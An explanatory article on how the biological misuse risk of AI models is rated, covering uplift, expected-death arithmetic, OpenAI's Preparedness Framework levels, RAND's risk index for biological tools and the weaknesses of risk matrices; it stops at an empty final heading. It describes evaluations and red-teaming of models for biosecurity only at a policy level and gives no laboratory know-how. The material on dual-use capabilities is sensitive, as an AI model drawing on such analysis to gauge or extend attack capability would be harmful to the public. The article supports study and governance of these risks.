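# Quantitative and qualitative risk scoring for the dual-use biological capabilities of AI models

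## What a biological risk score measures

A biological risk score measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model adds to the danger that someone will use biology to cause deliberate harm. Developers rate their own models before release, and governments and research institutes rate models that others built. Most ratings are words or colours, such as low, moderate and high, or green, amber and red. A few are numbers with a unit, such as expected deaths per year.

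The ratings exist because many of these models' abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve legitimate biology and could also serve an attacker. A model that helps a student work out why an experiment failed could give an attacker the same help. The supply of such models is growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. The review also distinguishes biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. Risk scores for AI models mostly concern biosecurity.

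### Language models and biological tools

"AI for biology" covers two kinds of software. A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns mainly from text written by people and answers in text. A biological tool learns from biological data, such as protein sequences, and does a specialised job like proposing a new protein or predicting the effect of a mutation.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models and biological design tools affect the risk of misuse differently. Language models mostly spread existing knowledge. They gather scattered literature, explain it and help with troubleshooting, which lowers barriers for individuals, small groups and states. Biological design tools may raise the ceiling, meaning the worst thing that the most skilled actors could design. They help beginners less, because using them well takes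 training in molecular biology and computing, and a new design still needs repeated rounds of building and testing.

The claim about the ceiling is the more contested of the two. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, saw no reason to think that an AI tool would produce a design that ordinary laboratory methods could not reach with enough trial and error. On that view, a biological tool saves time and money, and an assessor should assume the consequences of an attack are the same with or without it until someone shows otherwise. Walsh may well be right in principle, but attackers do not have unlimited rounds of trial and error, and a design that ordinary methods would take thirty years to reach is for practical purposes a new one. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to record a tool's effect as a worse outcome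 or as a higher chance of an outcome that was already possible.

Sandbrink also expected the two kinds of model to become harder to separate as language models began operating biological tools for less skilled users. Language models now do this. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for language models that run bioinformatics software and analyse biological data on their own. An assessor of such a system needs evidence about the language model, the tools, and the two working together.

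Evaluators cannot question a model in English if it reads and writes only protein sequences, so they need different evidence from the kind they usually use. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that evaluators can test a language model with written questions, or with a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. To test a biological tool, they need a computational task. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, reused ProteinGym, an existing set of performance tests for protein prediction. A good result on such a task does not show that the tool's designs work. That requires testing in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material, and testing a dangerous design could itself cause an accident. Walsh holds that nobody should make dangerous agents merely to test a tool's predictions,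 and the US government has asked for harmless stand-ins.

Walsh suggested measuring a tool by how many rounds of design, building and testing it saves. Published results rarely make this count possible. In one antibody study, a machine-learning method beat a traditional one by a factor of nearly 29, but the team had spent more than twelve months developing the machine-learning method and did not run extra rounds of the traditional one to see how much its results would improve.

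### Capability, uplift, probability and consequence

Suppose a hypothetical language model, Model Q, answers 90 per cent of a set of hard laboratory questions correctly. This score measures capability, which is what the model can do under test. Uplift is the change in what a person can achieve with the model, compared with the same person using other available tools. A professor of virology may get no uplift from Model Q. A novice, someone without specialist training in the task, may get a lot, or none, because knowing the answer does not supply the skill to carry it out. A model's uplift can therefore be stated only for a particular person, task and baseline (the level of success without the model).

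The probability of harm also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how many of them try, and whether they overcome all the obstacles unrelated to information. Consequence, the amount of harm if they succeed, depends partly on factors that have little to do with the model, such as how quickly a health service responds.

A score's name does not reliably indicate which of these it measures. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) reports a "Biosecurity Risk Score" that rose, pooled over the tested models, from 0.359 with one attempt and no tools to 0.475 with tools and several rounds. The models' setup changed between the two runs, but the number of people who intend harm and society's defences did not, so the rise is best read as a gain in capability.

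The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small paper-only trial of whether Beam, a new model, helped novices more than Kimi K3, another AI model. The report treats the result as one piece of evidence on biological risk rather than as a standalone measure. It nonetheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with a large outlier. Comparing two models also measures only the difference between them, and finding out whether either one helps at all requires a group without AI.

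### Risk as a set of scenarios

In its early days the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to define the word in their own way, as Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis*. A definition that many risk analysts do share comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, they wrote, is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set:

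R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats very different risks as equal. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both give 10 expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They preferred a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Engineers still find the single figure useful. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, sums probability times consequence over all scenarios, expresses the result in deaths or euros per year, and recommends the curve as a companion. To cover scenarios that nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row called "other" to the list and arguing openly about its probability. This seems sensible in biosecurity, where the list is certainly incomplete.

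Walsh applied the definition to AI by writing each scenario in the set twice, once without AI and once with the actor also using AI. AI adds to risk where it makes a scenario more probable or more harmful, as long as it does not reduce the other factor by more. AI's contribution to risk is the difference between the two sets.

To show the arithmetic, Walsh split a scenario into five steps, from idea to use, and multiplied their probabilities. The inputs came from an OpenAI study in which 100 people worked on five written planning tasks. All of them had the internet, and half also had a chatbot. Experts marked the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the marks as probabilities and ran 10,000 simulated draws. The average product was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. Multiplying by an assumed toll of 100,000 deaths gives 500 and 1,700 expected deaths, a difference of 1,200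 attributed to the chatbot.

Walsh presents the figure as notional, and it should be treated as such. A score of 7 out of 10 means that a written answer contained most of the key steps, which is not evidence that a person would succeed seven times in ten. Walsh also reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Multiplying the steps together magnifies small differences. A rise of about 28 per cent in each of five steps is enough to multiply the product by 3.4, taking it from 0.005 to 0.017. The 1,200 deaths are per attempt, and the estimate does not include how often anyone makes an attempt.

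Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include that frequency. For each pathway to harm they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the expected harm per success (h). The AI contribution is then the sum, over all pathways, of

(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

For biology, they leave N and h blank and judge the available evidence too limited to support a number. The yearly probabilities below are invented to show how the subtraction works, and they already account for the number of attempts.

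| Scenario | Yearly probability without Model Q | With Model Q | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small outbreak | 2% | 3% | 50 | 1.0 → 1.5 |
| Large outbreak | 0.010% | 0.012% | 100,000 | 10 → 12 |
| Total | | | | 11 → 13.5 |

Model Q contributes 2.5 expected deaths per year. Four fifths of that comes from the large outbreak, whose probability rose by two in 100,000, a change far too small to observe directly. A biological tool could instead change the table by raising the number of deaths in a scenario or by adding a scenario that would not exist without AI.

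### One model, three kinds of score

An ordinal scale gives the order of items but not the distances between them, so "high" is above "moderate" by an unknown amount. A ratio scale, such as deaths per year, has equal units and a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another. The terms come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Statisticians have long had reservations about them. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticized people who use the scheme to guide the design of statistical software for ignoring both the old objections and decades of progress in data analysis. Risk labels raise a narrower problem, which is that a statement about the size of the gap between "moderate" and "high" has no meaning if no one has defined that gap.

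NIST's *Measurements for Information Security* (2020), a glossary from the US standards agency, similarly sorts risk assessments into three types. Qualitative assessment uses non-numerical categories. Semi-quantitative assessment uses bins or representative numbers whose meaning does not carry over to other contexts. Quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions inside and outside the assessment. Here is Model Q rated in each way, again with invented figures.

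| Family | Rating of Model Q | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Category rating | "Moderate" | Model Q ranks above models rated low and below models rated high |
| Semi-quantitative score | Capability high (3) + uplift moderate (2) + consequence high (3) = 8 out of 9 | The labels, and the rule for adding them |
| Quantitative risk estimate | 2.5 additional expected deaths per year, with a 90% credible interval from 0.1 to 40 | A model at 5 contributes twice as much; the figure also compares with other causes of death |

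The score of 8 out of 9 only ranks risk, as the word "moderate" does, even though it is a number like the estimate in deaths. If the reviewers had coded their labels as 1, 2 and 10, which keeps the same order, Model Q would have scored 22 out of 30 and dropped from 89 to 73 per cent of the maximum, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed. Walsh's marks out of ten have the same weakness.

Expressing an estimate in deaths per year does not make it accurate, so the credible interval (the range that, given the model and the evidence, holds the true value with a stated probability) matters as much as the central figure. Kaplan and Garrick saw probability as the language for handling a lack of data, so they disagreed with the objection, sometimes raised, that nobody should use probabilities with so little data. Where evidence is thin, an honest interval is very wide, and a decision-maker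 can at least see its width, whereas a rating of "moderate" also covers a range but does not show how wide it is.

### Two meanings of calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of many events, about one in ten should happen. A label is calibrated when it matches a defined level of risk. If a developer announced that "moderate" covers one to ten additional expected deaths per year, Model Q's estimate of 2.5 would fit its "moderate" rating.

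Kaplan and Garrick defined what numbers on the probability scale mean, as that developer would do for the label. They suggested imagining a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. With this definition, two people who give a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow's race understand each other exactly, even if both are bad at judging horses.

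A developer could define its labels within a week, but checking probabilities of attack against events is much harder because, as Anterola and colleagues note, successful sophisticated biological attacks have a modern base rate of effectively zero. Even the baseline risk without AI must therefore be estimated from almost no past attacks of this kind.

### From a test result to a decision

Getting from a laboratory quiz to a release decision involves four stages: test result, uplift, probability of harm and decision. Model Q's score of 90 per cent is evidence of uplift only if people with the model do better than similar people who have search engines, textbooks and older models. Estimating the probability of harm from uplift also requires some estimate of how many people try to cause harm and how well they do at the steps where the model can't help them.

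The decision to release a model also depends on the potential consequences and on how much risk is tolerable. Pannu and colleagues want developers to link results to thresholds and responses set in advance. Walsh would also weigh the technology's benefits, which are about as hard to quantify as its risks. Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor for access. This factor is 1 for a public interface, falls below 1 when the developer restricts who may use the model, and can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards. The same test result can therefore support release in one form and count against it in another.

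## Low, moderate and high ratings and why they came first

Early assessors had no measurements of the two middle stages, uplift and probability of harm, so they mostly skipped them and went straight from a mixture of evidence to a label. The procedure is much the same everywhere. A panel or a developer lists the factors that matter, reads the literature and the reports of red-teamers (people who try to draw harmful output from a model), argues about what the evidence means, and agrees on a rating. The rating depends mostly on that argument, but outsiders usually see only the result.

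### Twelve capabilities ranked by concern

The method is older than chatbots. The US Department of Defense wanted to know how worried it should be about synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts, and it asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) chose four factors:

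- usability of the technology, meaning how far the techniques have developed and who can get hold of them
- usability as a weapon, which covers production, delivery, the likely number of casualties and how predictable the effects are
- requirements of actors, meaning the expertise and resources an attacker would need
- potential for mitigation, meaning what defenders could do before and after an attack

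The committee discussed twelve capabilities one at a time against these factors, then gave each an overall level of concern relative to the others. It placed three at the highest level, two at moderate-to-high, four at moderate, two at lower and one at minimal. It rated human gene drives, genetic changes that spread by inheritance, as minimal because an attacker would have to wait for generations of people to have children. It rated creating entirely new pathogens only "lower" because the design problems were so hard.

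The levels are only relative, so the ranking would have stayed the same if all twelve capabilities had become ten times as dangerous. The top level also mixes different problems. Two capabilities were there because the technology was easy to use, and another because it was so novel that defenders would struggle to respond. A defence ministry would spend its money quite differently on these two problems. The committee's summary contains no formula for combining the factors, so a reader who disagrees with the committee about one factor cannot work out whether the level should change.

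The committee called its ranking a snapshot in time. For eleven of the twelve capabilities, it also named the bottlenecks that limited an attacker and the developments that might remove them. That list is arguably more useful than the ranking, since a later reader can check it item by item.

### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI applied the same approach to AI models in December 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set levels for four areas of risk, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. "We really need to have science," OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Little of that science existed at the time, and the company described its own thresholds as speculative in the framework.

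| Level | What the model does | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release |
| Medium | Meaningfully improves an expert's ability to create a known threat | Release |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives meaningful help that enables anyone with basic training to create a threat | Further development, but no release |
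| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enables anyone at all to create a known one, or carries out the full engineering cycle without a person | Neither |

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice. Its Preparedness team would first test the most dangerous version it could make without safeguards, including copies trained further for the particular misuse. It would then repeat the tests with safeguards. The permissions in the table depended on this second rating. An internal Safety Advisory Group would weigh the evidence and recommend next steps, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

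OpenAI also published a mock scorecard to show what evidence might support each label. In its example of a "low" rating for biology, biologists with doctorates would do no better on a written planning task with a chatbot and a search engine than with a search engine alone. OpenAI had no results yet, so the scorecard used the placeholder "X% vs X%".

The word "meaningfully" is the weak point of the biology scale. OpenAI gave an example of a medium-level gain for cyberattacks, saving more than half the time on key tasks, but it gave no such figure for biology. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the label. When OpenAI reported its 2024 trial, it remarked that such a threshold is hard to calibrate. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but found it very vague in places and thought it depended on OpenAI honouring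 its spirit.

OpenAI still used the scale for GPT-4o. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model in four phases, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rates it low in three areas and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI based the biology rating on how much the model improved experts' and novices' answers to questions relevant to creating a threat. It wrote the questions and marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work, and concluded that the model fell short of medium. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that a later model reached medium for CBRN threats, but the rules allowed OpenAI to release models at either level.

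OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, replaced the scale. It keeps only High and Critical, and drops the lower two levels because, it says, they had played no part in operations. It also describes the remaining two as capability thresholds, which is more accurate than the 2023 document's term "risk levels", since nearly every definition in that document described what a model could do. Under the 2023 rules, a model rated "high" without safeguards could still be released if safeguards brought a second rating down to "medium". The change to the release rule was therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, having previously ruled out anything above medium. Safeguards no longer have to lower a second rating, and the Safety Advisory Group instead judges whether they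 reduce the risk enough.

Labels are still in use. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model its first Critical designation, for cybersecurity rather than biology.

### Rating by the difficulty of the design task

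OpenAI's levels depend mainly on who gets the help. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a second National Academies committee, rates biological tools by how hard the design task is. It covers three tasks of increasing complexity. The committee concluded that existing tools could help design simple biomolecules such as proteins and toxins. It saw some promise and several serious limits in using them to modify an existing pathogen to make it more harmful, and it concluded that they could not help design a new virus from scratch.

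Much of the reasoning behind the ratings concerns data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from several hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Researchers can also measure a protein's structure directly. By contrast, how easily a virus spreads depends on many genes, the host and the environment, and the data linking such traits to genetic sequences are sparse and noisy.

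The committee supported this by comparison with adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies in forms that cannot replicate. These viruses are one of the few groups for which researchers have good data linking sequence to the type of cell the virus enters. Even so, designers who want to change which cells the virus enters have AI generate many candidates, then discard most of them over repeated rounds of laboratory testing. If one-shot design fails for a well-studied virus that does not need to reproduce, it is reasonable to doubt that it would work for a virus that does.

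The National Academies committee said that its work was not a formal risk assessment, which would also have to consider intent, and it referred readers to the 2018 factors for the wider picture. The three answers are therefore ratings of capability, and they apply to benefits as much as to harms, because a therapeutic antibody is also a single protein. The committee observed that such an antibody faces far fewer obstacles between design and product than a virus does.

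These answers describe the tools of late 2024, so a reader in 2026 has to check them against newer tools. The committee named four developments to watch for: accurate prediction of how a pathogen spreads and causes disease, design of complete replicating agents, designs that need hardly any laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories.

### Assessing tools from published papers

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead proposed that governments regularly carry out, in private, a process close to the committee's public one. Halstead wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, when nobody had published a risk assessment of these tools. Under the proposal, officials first list the capabilities that would be dangerous and judge how much risk a tool with each one would create. They then search the academic and industry literature for evidence that released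 tools have these capabilities. The findings guide what to do next, which might be further tests, guidance for developers or new rules.

The argument for assessing models by reading papers rests mostly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Red-teamers who test a chatbot usually check whether it will pass on dangerous information that experts already have, but a red team working with a biological tool might produce dangerous information that nobody had before. Computing power is also a weak indicator of danger. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report biological models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Halstead counted at most three publicly known models above that threshold. Larger language models tend to be more capable, but the relationship between size and danger is probably weaker for biological tools because they are so varied.

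Literature review is safe and inexpensive, and it seems a sensible first step, but it has considerable limits. Scientists publish papers to show that a tool does something useful, so the absence of a paper about a dangerous use is weak evidence that the tool lacks the ability. The review also comes after release, and most leading biological tools are open source, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Halstead would keep the results from the public because they could draw attention to hazardous work. That reason is hard to dispute, but secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the rating.

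### Why assessors chose words

Some of the reasons for using categories are permanent. One is the shortage of attacks to count, which everyone hopes will last. But this shortage does not favour words over numbers, because "the risk is low" is also a claim about frequency and just as hard to check.

Testing biological tools will also remain dangerous, and assessors have to rely on expert judgement where harmless stand-ins fall short. The danger matters much less for language models, because evaluators can safely measure whether a chatbot helps people with harmless laboratory work. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists wet-lab studies among the evidence the company may seek.

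Secrecy will also last. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats off its main list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Biology has more open literature, but the 2018 committee deliberately left useful detail out of its examples of misuse, and Halstead gave none. A panel that has to keep its working secret can still publish its answer. With access to classified evidence, it could release a range of expected deaths about as safely as the word "moderate", and outsiders would have to take either on trust.

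A better argument for labels is that there are few possible decisions. Under OpenAI's first framework, a model could be released, stay in development or be stopped. Three outcomes do not need a hundred-point scale, or even the four levels that the framework used. A forum commentary on GPT-4o, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, complained that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all", and OpenAI later removed them for much the same reason. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, defended the lower levels as an aid to thought and imagined a scale from 0.0 for no danger to 4.0 for critical. The decimals were evidently meant to show how far along a model was, as was OpenAI's term "borderline medium". If it is reasonably accurate, an estimate with a cut-off gives a decision-maker the same few options and also shows how close the model is to the cut-off.

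Other reasons for using ratings first came from a lack of data, so later studies can weaken them. In 2023 developers had no agreed unit of biological capability. Uplift now serves as one for language models, and trials can supply the percentages that OpenAI's mock scorecard left as X. Biological tools still lack a common unit because few researchers count the rounds of laboratory work that a tool saves.

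Fast releases belong partly in this group. In 2025, OpenAI cited its faster release pace as a reason to rely on automated tests, with occasional slower studies to check them. Automated tests produce numbers, so a faster pace is a reason to avoid long trials but not a reason to prefer verbal ratings. Developers lack evidence of how scores on quick tests relate to the results of slow trials, and every trial that includes both kinds of measurement supplies some.

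More data will only partly address the fear of false precision. It will narrow the intervals around estimates, but it will not make people quote those intervals. A developer that publishes an estimate of 2.5 deaths per year can expect people to repeat the number alone, and Walsh's 1,200 deaths are easier to remember than the warning that the figure is notional. An assessor can reduce the problem by publishing only the range or only the order of magnitude. Verbal ratings can also mislead, because "low" sounds reassuring even if the panel knew very little.

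### What a label leaves unstated

Besides being easier to produce than a number, a good category rating comes with its reasons. The 2025 committee that answered "no" on virus design also explained that the data are lacking, that laboratory work remains a bottleneck, and which developments would change the answer. Readers would learn none of this from a probability of 0.01 per cent given on its own.

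Categories also let experts stay within what they know. A virologist can judge whether a design task is feasible but has no special insight into how many people will attempt an attack next year. Anterola and colleagues left that number blank for biology. A rating of "moderate" can seem more honest than a guessed number.

Qualitative ratings usually still depend on guesses about quantities. OpenAI rated help for experts "medium" and help for people with basic training "high", explaining partly that the risk from experts is limited because they already have "significant domain expertise and reputation". Their expertise implies that the model adds little to what they can do, and their reputation presumably implies that few of them would try to cause harm.

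For illustration, suppose there are 20,000 experts and 5 million people with basic training, and one person in a million in each group attempts an attack each year. That makes 0.02 attempts a year by experts and 5 by the larger group. A "medium" model that raises the experts' chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent adds 0.004 successful attacks a year. A "high" model that raises the larger group's chance from zero to 0.1 per cent adds 0.005, nearly the same number. If it raises their chance to 1 per cent, it adds 0.05, more than twelve times as many as the "medium" model. OpenAI's ordering may well be right, but whether "high" is slightly worse than "medium" or far worse depends on numbers that nobody wrote down, so critics cannot dispute them.

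Better definitions can make some of these assumptions explicit without a full numerical estimate. In 2023 OpenAI compared its models with "existing resources", giving textbooks and search engines as examples. If older chatbots also count as existing resources, the baseline rises every year, and a series of models could each be rated "low" for adding little to the one before, even as the total help available grew a great deal. The 2025 version fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021, but it still requires the help to be "meaningful" without giving a figure for that.

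## Scoring tools for biological software and the arithmetic of labels

Two recent scoring tools record some of these assumptions. RAND, an American research organisation, contributed to both. Each tool splits a rating into parts that reviewers score separately, so critics can at least object to a particular score. Most of the problems start when these scores are combined into an overall rating.

### The Global Risk Index

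RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. It resembles the survey of published evidence that Halstead wanted governments to carry out. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026), describes the method. The team defined eight categories of tool, ranging from protein engineering to the simulation and automation of experiments. It found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches. (The 1,107 tools in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* appear to be another count from the same survey, since both figures cover 76 countries.) The team judged that 367 of the tools might have frontier capabilities, and picked a "minimal set" of 57 to rate.

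The team rated each of the 57 tools on two measures. The first, misuse-relevant capability, covers what the tool can do that an attacker would want. The second, maturity and availability, covers how finished the tool is and how easily people can get it. The team combined the two ratings into a composite score, which puts the tool in one of three bands.

| Band | Label | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
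| Red | Recommended action | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action | 15 | 26% |
| Unflagged | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Anyone who builds a composite of this kind has to decide how far a high rating for capability offsets a low one for availability, and vice versa. A very capable tool that its developer shares with a few laboratories may be more or less worrying than a weaker tool that anyone can download, and biology alone cannot settle which is the greater concern. The two ratings also change differently over time. A developer can raise a tool's availability overnight by publishing it, but cannot lower it again, because people keep their copies.

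Neither rating is a probability or a loss, so a red rating is not an estimate of expected deaths. The team chose the 57 tools to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities rather than sampling at random, so the share rated red, 23 per cent, may not be the same across all 1,131 tools.

A red rating doesn't oblige anyone to act. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper assessment of the priority tools, including red-teaming, and investment in safeguards and oversight. RAND's project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, describes amber as calling for case-by-case follow-up. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, looked for rules that might make such recommendations binding. They focused on protein engineering, the category in which the Index flagged the most items for immediate action, and reviewed 14 American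 and four British laws, policies and guidance documents. None had an enforceable trigger that applies to an AI-generated protein design before someone makes the protein. Their hackathon paper had no independent legal review, so it may have missed something, but it is hard to name an obvious counterexample.

Restricting access would come too late for many of the red tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that 61.5 per cent of them are fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

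### RAND's scoring tool for viral design

In February 2026, Williams, Del Castello and colleagues at RAND published *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a paper about when chatbots should refuse biology questions, describes the tool as having two components. The first scores the impact of modifying a virus's functions and covers five of them, including transmission. The second scores the actor, based on how much skill the work demands and how far AI adds to the skill the actor already has.

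The Index rates a piece of software, whereas the RAND tool rates a use of AI by a particular kind of person. With the RAND tool, the same software can therefore score differently for a student and an experienced virologist. Scoring also takes longer, because five functions and, say, four skill levels already give 20 cases for each AI system.

It is important to score the skill a task requires separately from what AI contributes. Suppose a trained student could make some modification without any help from AI. The risk might then be high, but AI would contribute almost none of it, so restricting the AI system would barely reduce it. If a single score rose both when little skill was needed and when AI contributed a lot, a reader could not tell this case from one in which the modification depended on the AI system.

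Williams and colleagues caution that the thresholds on their scores still need either evidence or consensus behind them. Only evidence could show that cases above a threshold are more dangerous than cases below it. Expert agreement on where to draw the line may be good enough for running a committee, but it would not make the score calibrated.

### Multiplying labels

Suppose reviewers rate two tools for capability and availability, each on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Tool A is very capable but hard to obtain, so it gets 3 and 1. Tool B gets 2 for both. Which tool ranks higher depends on the rule for combining the two scores.

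| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the labels 1, 2, 3 and multiply | 3 | 4 | B |
| Number the labels 1, 2, 3 and add | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Number the labels 1, 2, 5 and multiply | 5 | 4 | A |
| Take the higher of the two labels | 3 | 2 | A |

As with Model Q's score, renumbering the labels changes the result even when no reviewer has changed their opinion. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this kind of semi-quantitative arithmetic as one of 24 problems.

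Some comparisons come out the same whatever numbers the labels are given. A tool rated 3 and 2 always ranks above a tool rated 2 and 2, because it is higher on one scale and equal on the other. Two three-step scales give nine combinations and 36 pairs of combinations. In 27 of the pairs, one combination is at least as high as the other on both scales. In the other nine, each combination is higher on one scale, so the ranking depends on the choice of numbers and rule. These nine pairs are the difficult cases in biology, because they compare a dangerous tool that few people can use with a milder one that everybody can use.

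Adding the labels is legitimate if each step represents a tenfold increase in some real quantity, such as the number of people able to use the tool or the deaths from a successful attack. The labels are then exponents, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. On such a scale, 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 describe the same risk, so the tie in the table is correct and the familiar practice of multiplying the labels gives the wrong answer. The UK's National Risk Register uses a multiplicative scale for likelihood, with each of its five categories covering probabilities five times higher than the one below, but its impact scale is ordinal. For biological tools, the hard part is finding a quantity that can represent "capability" on such a scale. Walsh's count of laboratory rounds saved is one candidate.

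### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of arithmetic, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a colour in every cell. Colouring the cells involves the same choice as numbering the labels. A grid also groups together everything between two cut-offs. For example, if the likelihood cut-off is 1 per cent a year and the severity cut-offs are 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, all events with a likelihood above 1 per cent a year and a death toll between 1,000 and 100,000 fall in the same cell.

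| Risk | Yearly probability | Deaths | Cell | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9% | 90,000 | Lower likelihood, middle severity | 810 |
| Y | 1.1% | 1,100 | Higher likelihood, middle severity | 12.1 |

Both risks fall in the middle severity column, but Y gets the worse rating because its likelihood is just above the cut-off. The expected loss from X is about 67 times larger than that from Y. Moving the cut-offs would correct the ranking of this pair but cause another pair to be misranked.

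In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, which he called range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher, as the grid above does. He also concluded that the colours are a poor guide to spending, since they do not show how much risk a given sum would remove.

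His most striking result is that ranking hazards at random can beat the matrix when likelihood falls as severity rises, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of the paper. For example, suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, both cut-offs are at the midpoint, and a hazard is "high" if it is above both, "low" if it is below both and "medium" otherwise.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
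|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 65% | 10 | Medium | 6.5 |
| In between | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |
| Rare and severe | 10% | 65 | Medium | 6.5 |

The only hazard rated "low" is more than twice as bad as either of the others. Tossing a coin would rank the hazards better, since it would put each pair in the right order half the time. Biological misuse may well follow the same pattern, in which likelihood falls as severity rises, because more people can carry out the crudest attacks and the worst ones need rare skill. If so, a matrix of likelihood against severity will probably rank biological risks badly, though nobody knows the true pattern well enough to say how badly.

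Cox then proposed a more modest requirement, called weak consistency, under which every risk in the top colour (red) must be larger than every risk in the bottom colour (green). A grid that meets this requirement cannot have a red cell sharing an edge with a green cell. Risks just either side of such an edge would be almost equal, but risk grows along the edge, so a green risk near the high end would be larger than a red risk near the low end. Amber cells must therefore separate red from green, and weak consistency does not restrict how an amber risk compares with a red or green one.

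Defenders of matrices mostly accept these results but dispute how much they matter. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values a matrix for keeping a workshop on track, prompting discussion (sometimes worth more than the rating itself) and drawing attention to the top priorities. Talbot also criticises a consequence table in Cox's paper as a poor example, and stresses Cox's conclusion that matrices should be used "with caution" and with careful explanation of the judgements in them. Krisper, by contrast, would avoid matrices altogether and use numbers throughout. Talbot is right that careful definitions help, because they reduce arguments about which cell a hazard belongs in, but X and Y above were exactly defined and were still ranked in the wrong order.

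People also tend to avoid the top and bottom of a scale, which is called centering bias. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, reports a review of 30 published papers that present the use of a risk matrix as good practice, and lists centering bias and range compression among the known deficiencies. On a three-step scale, centering bias results in many amber ratings.

### Reading "likely" and "unlikely"

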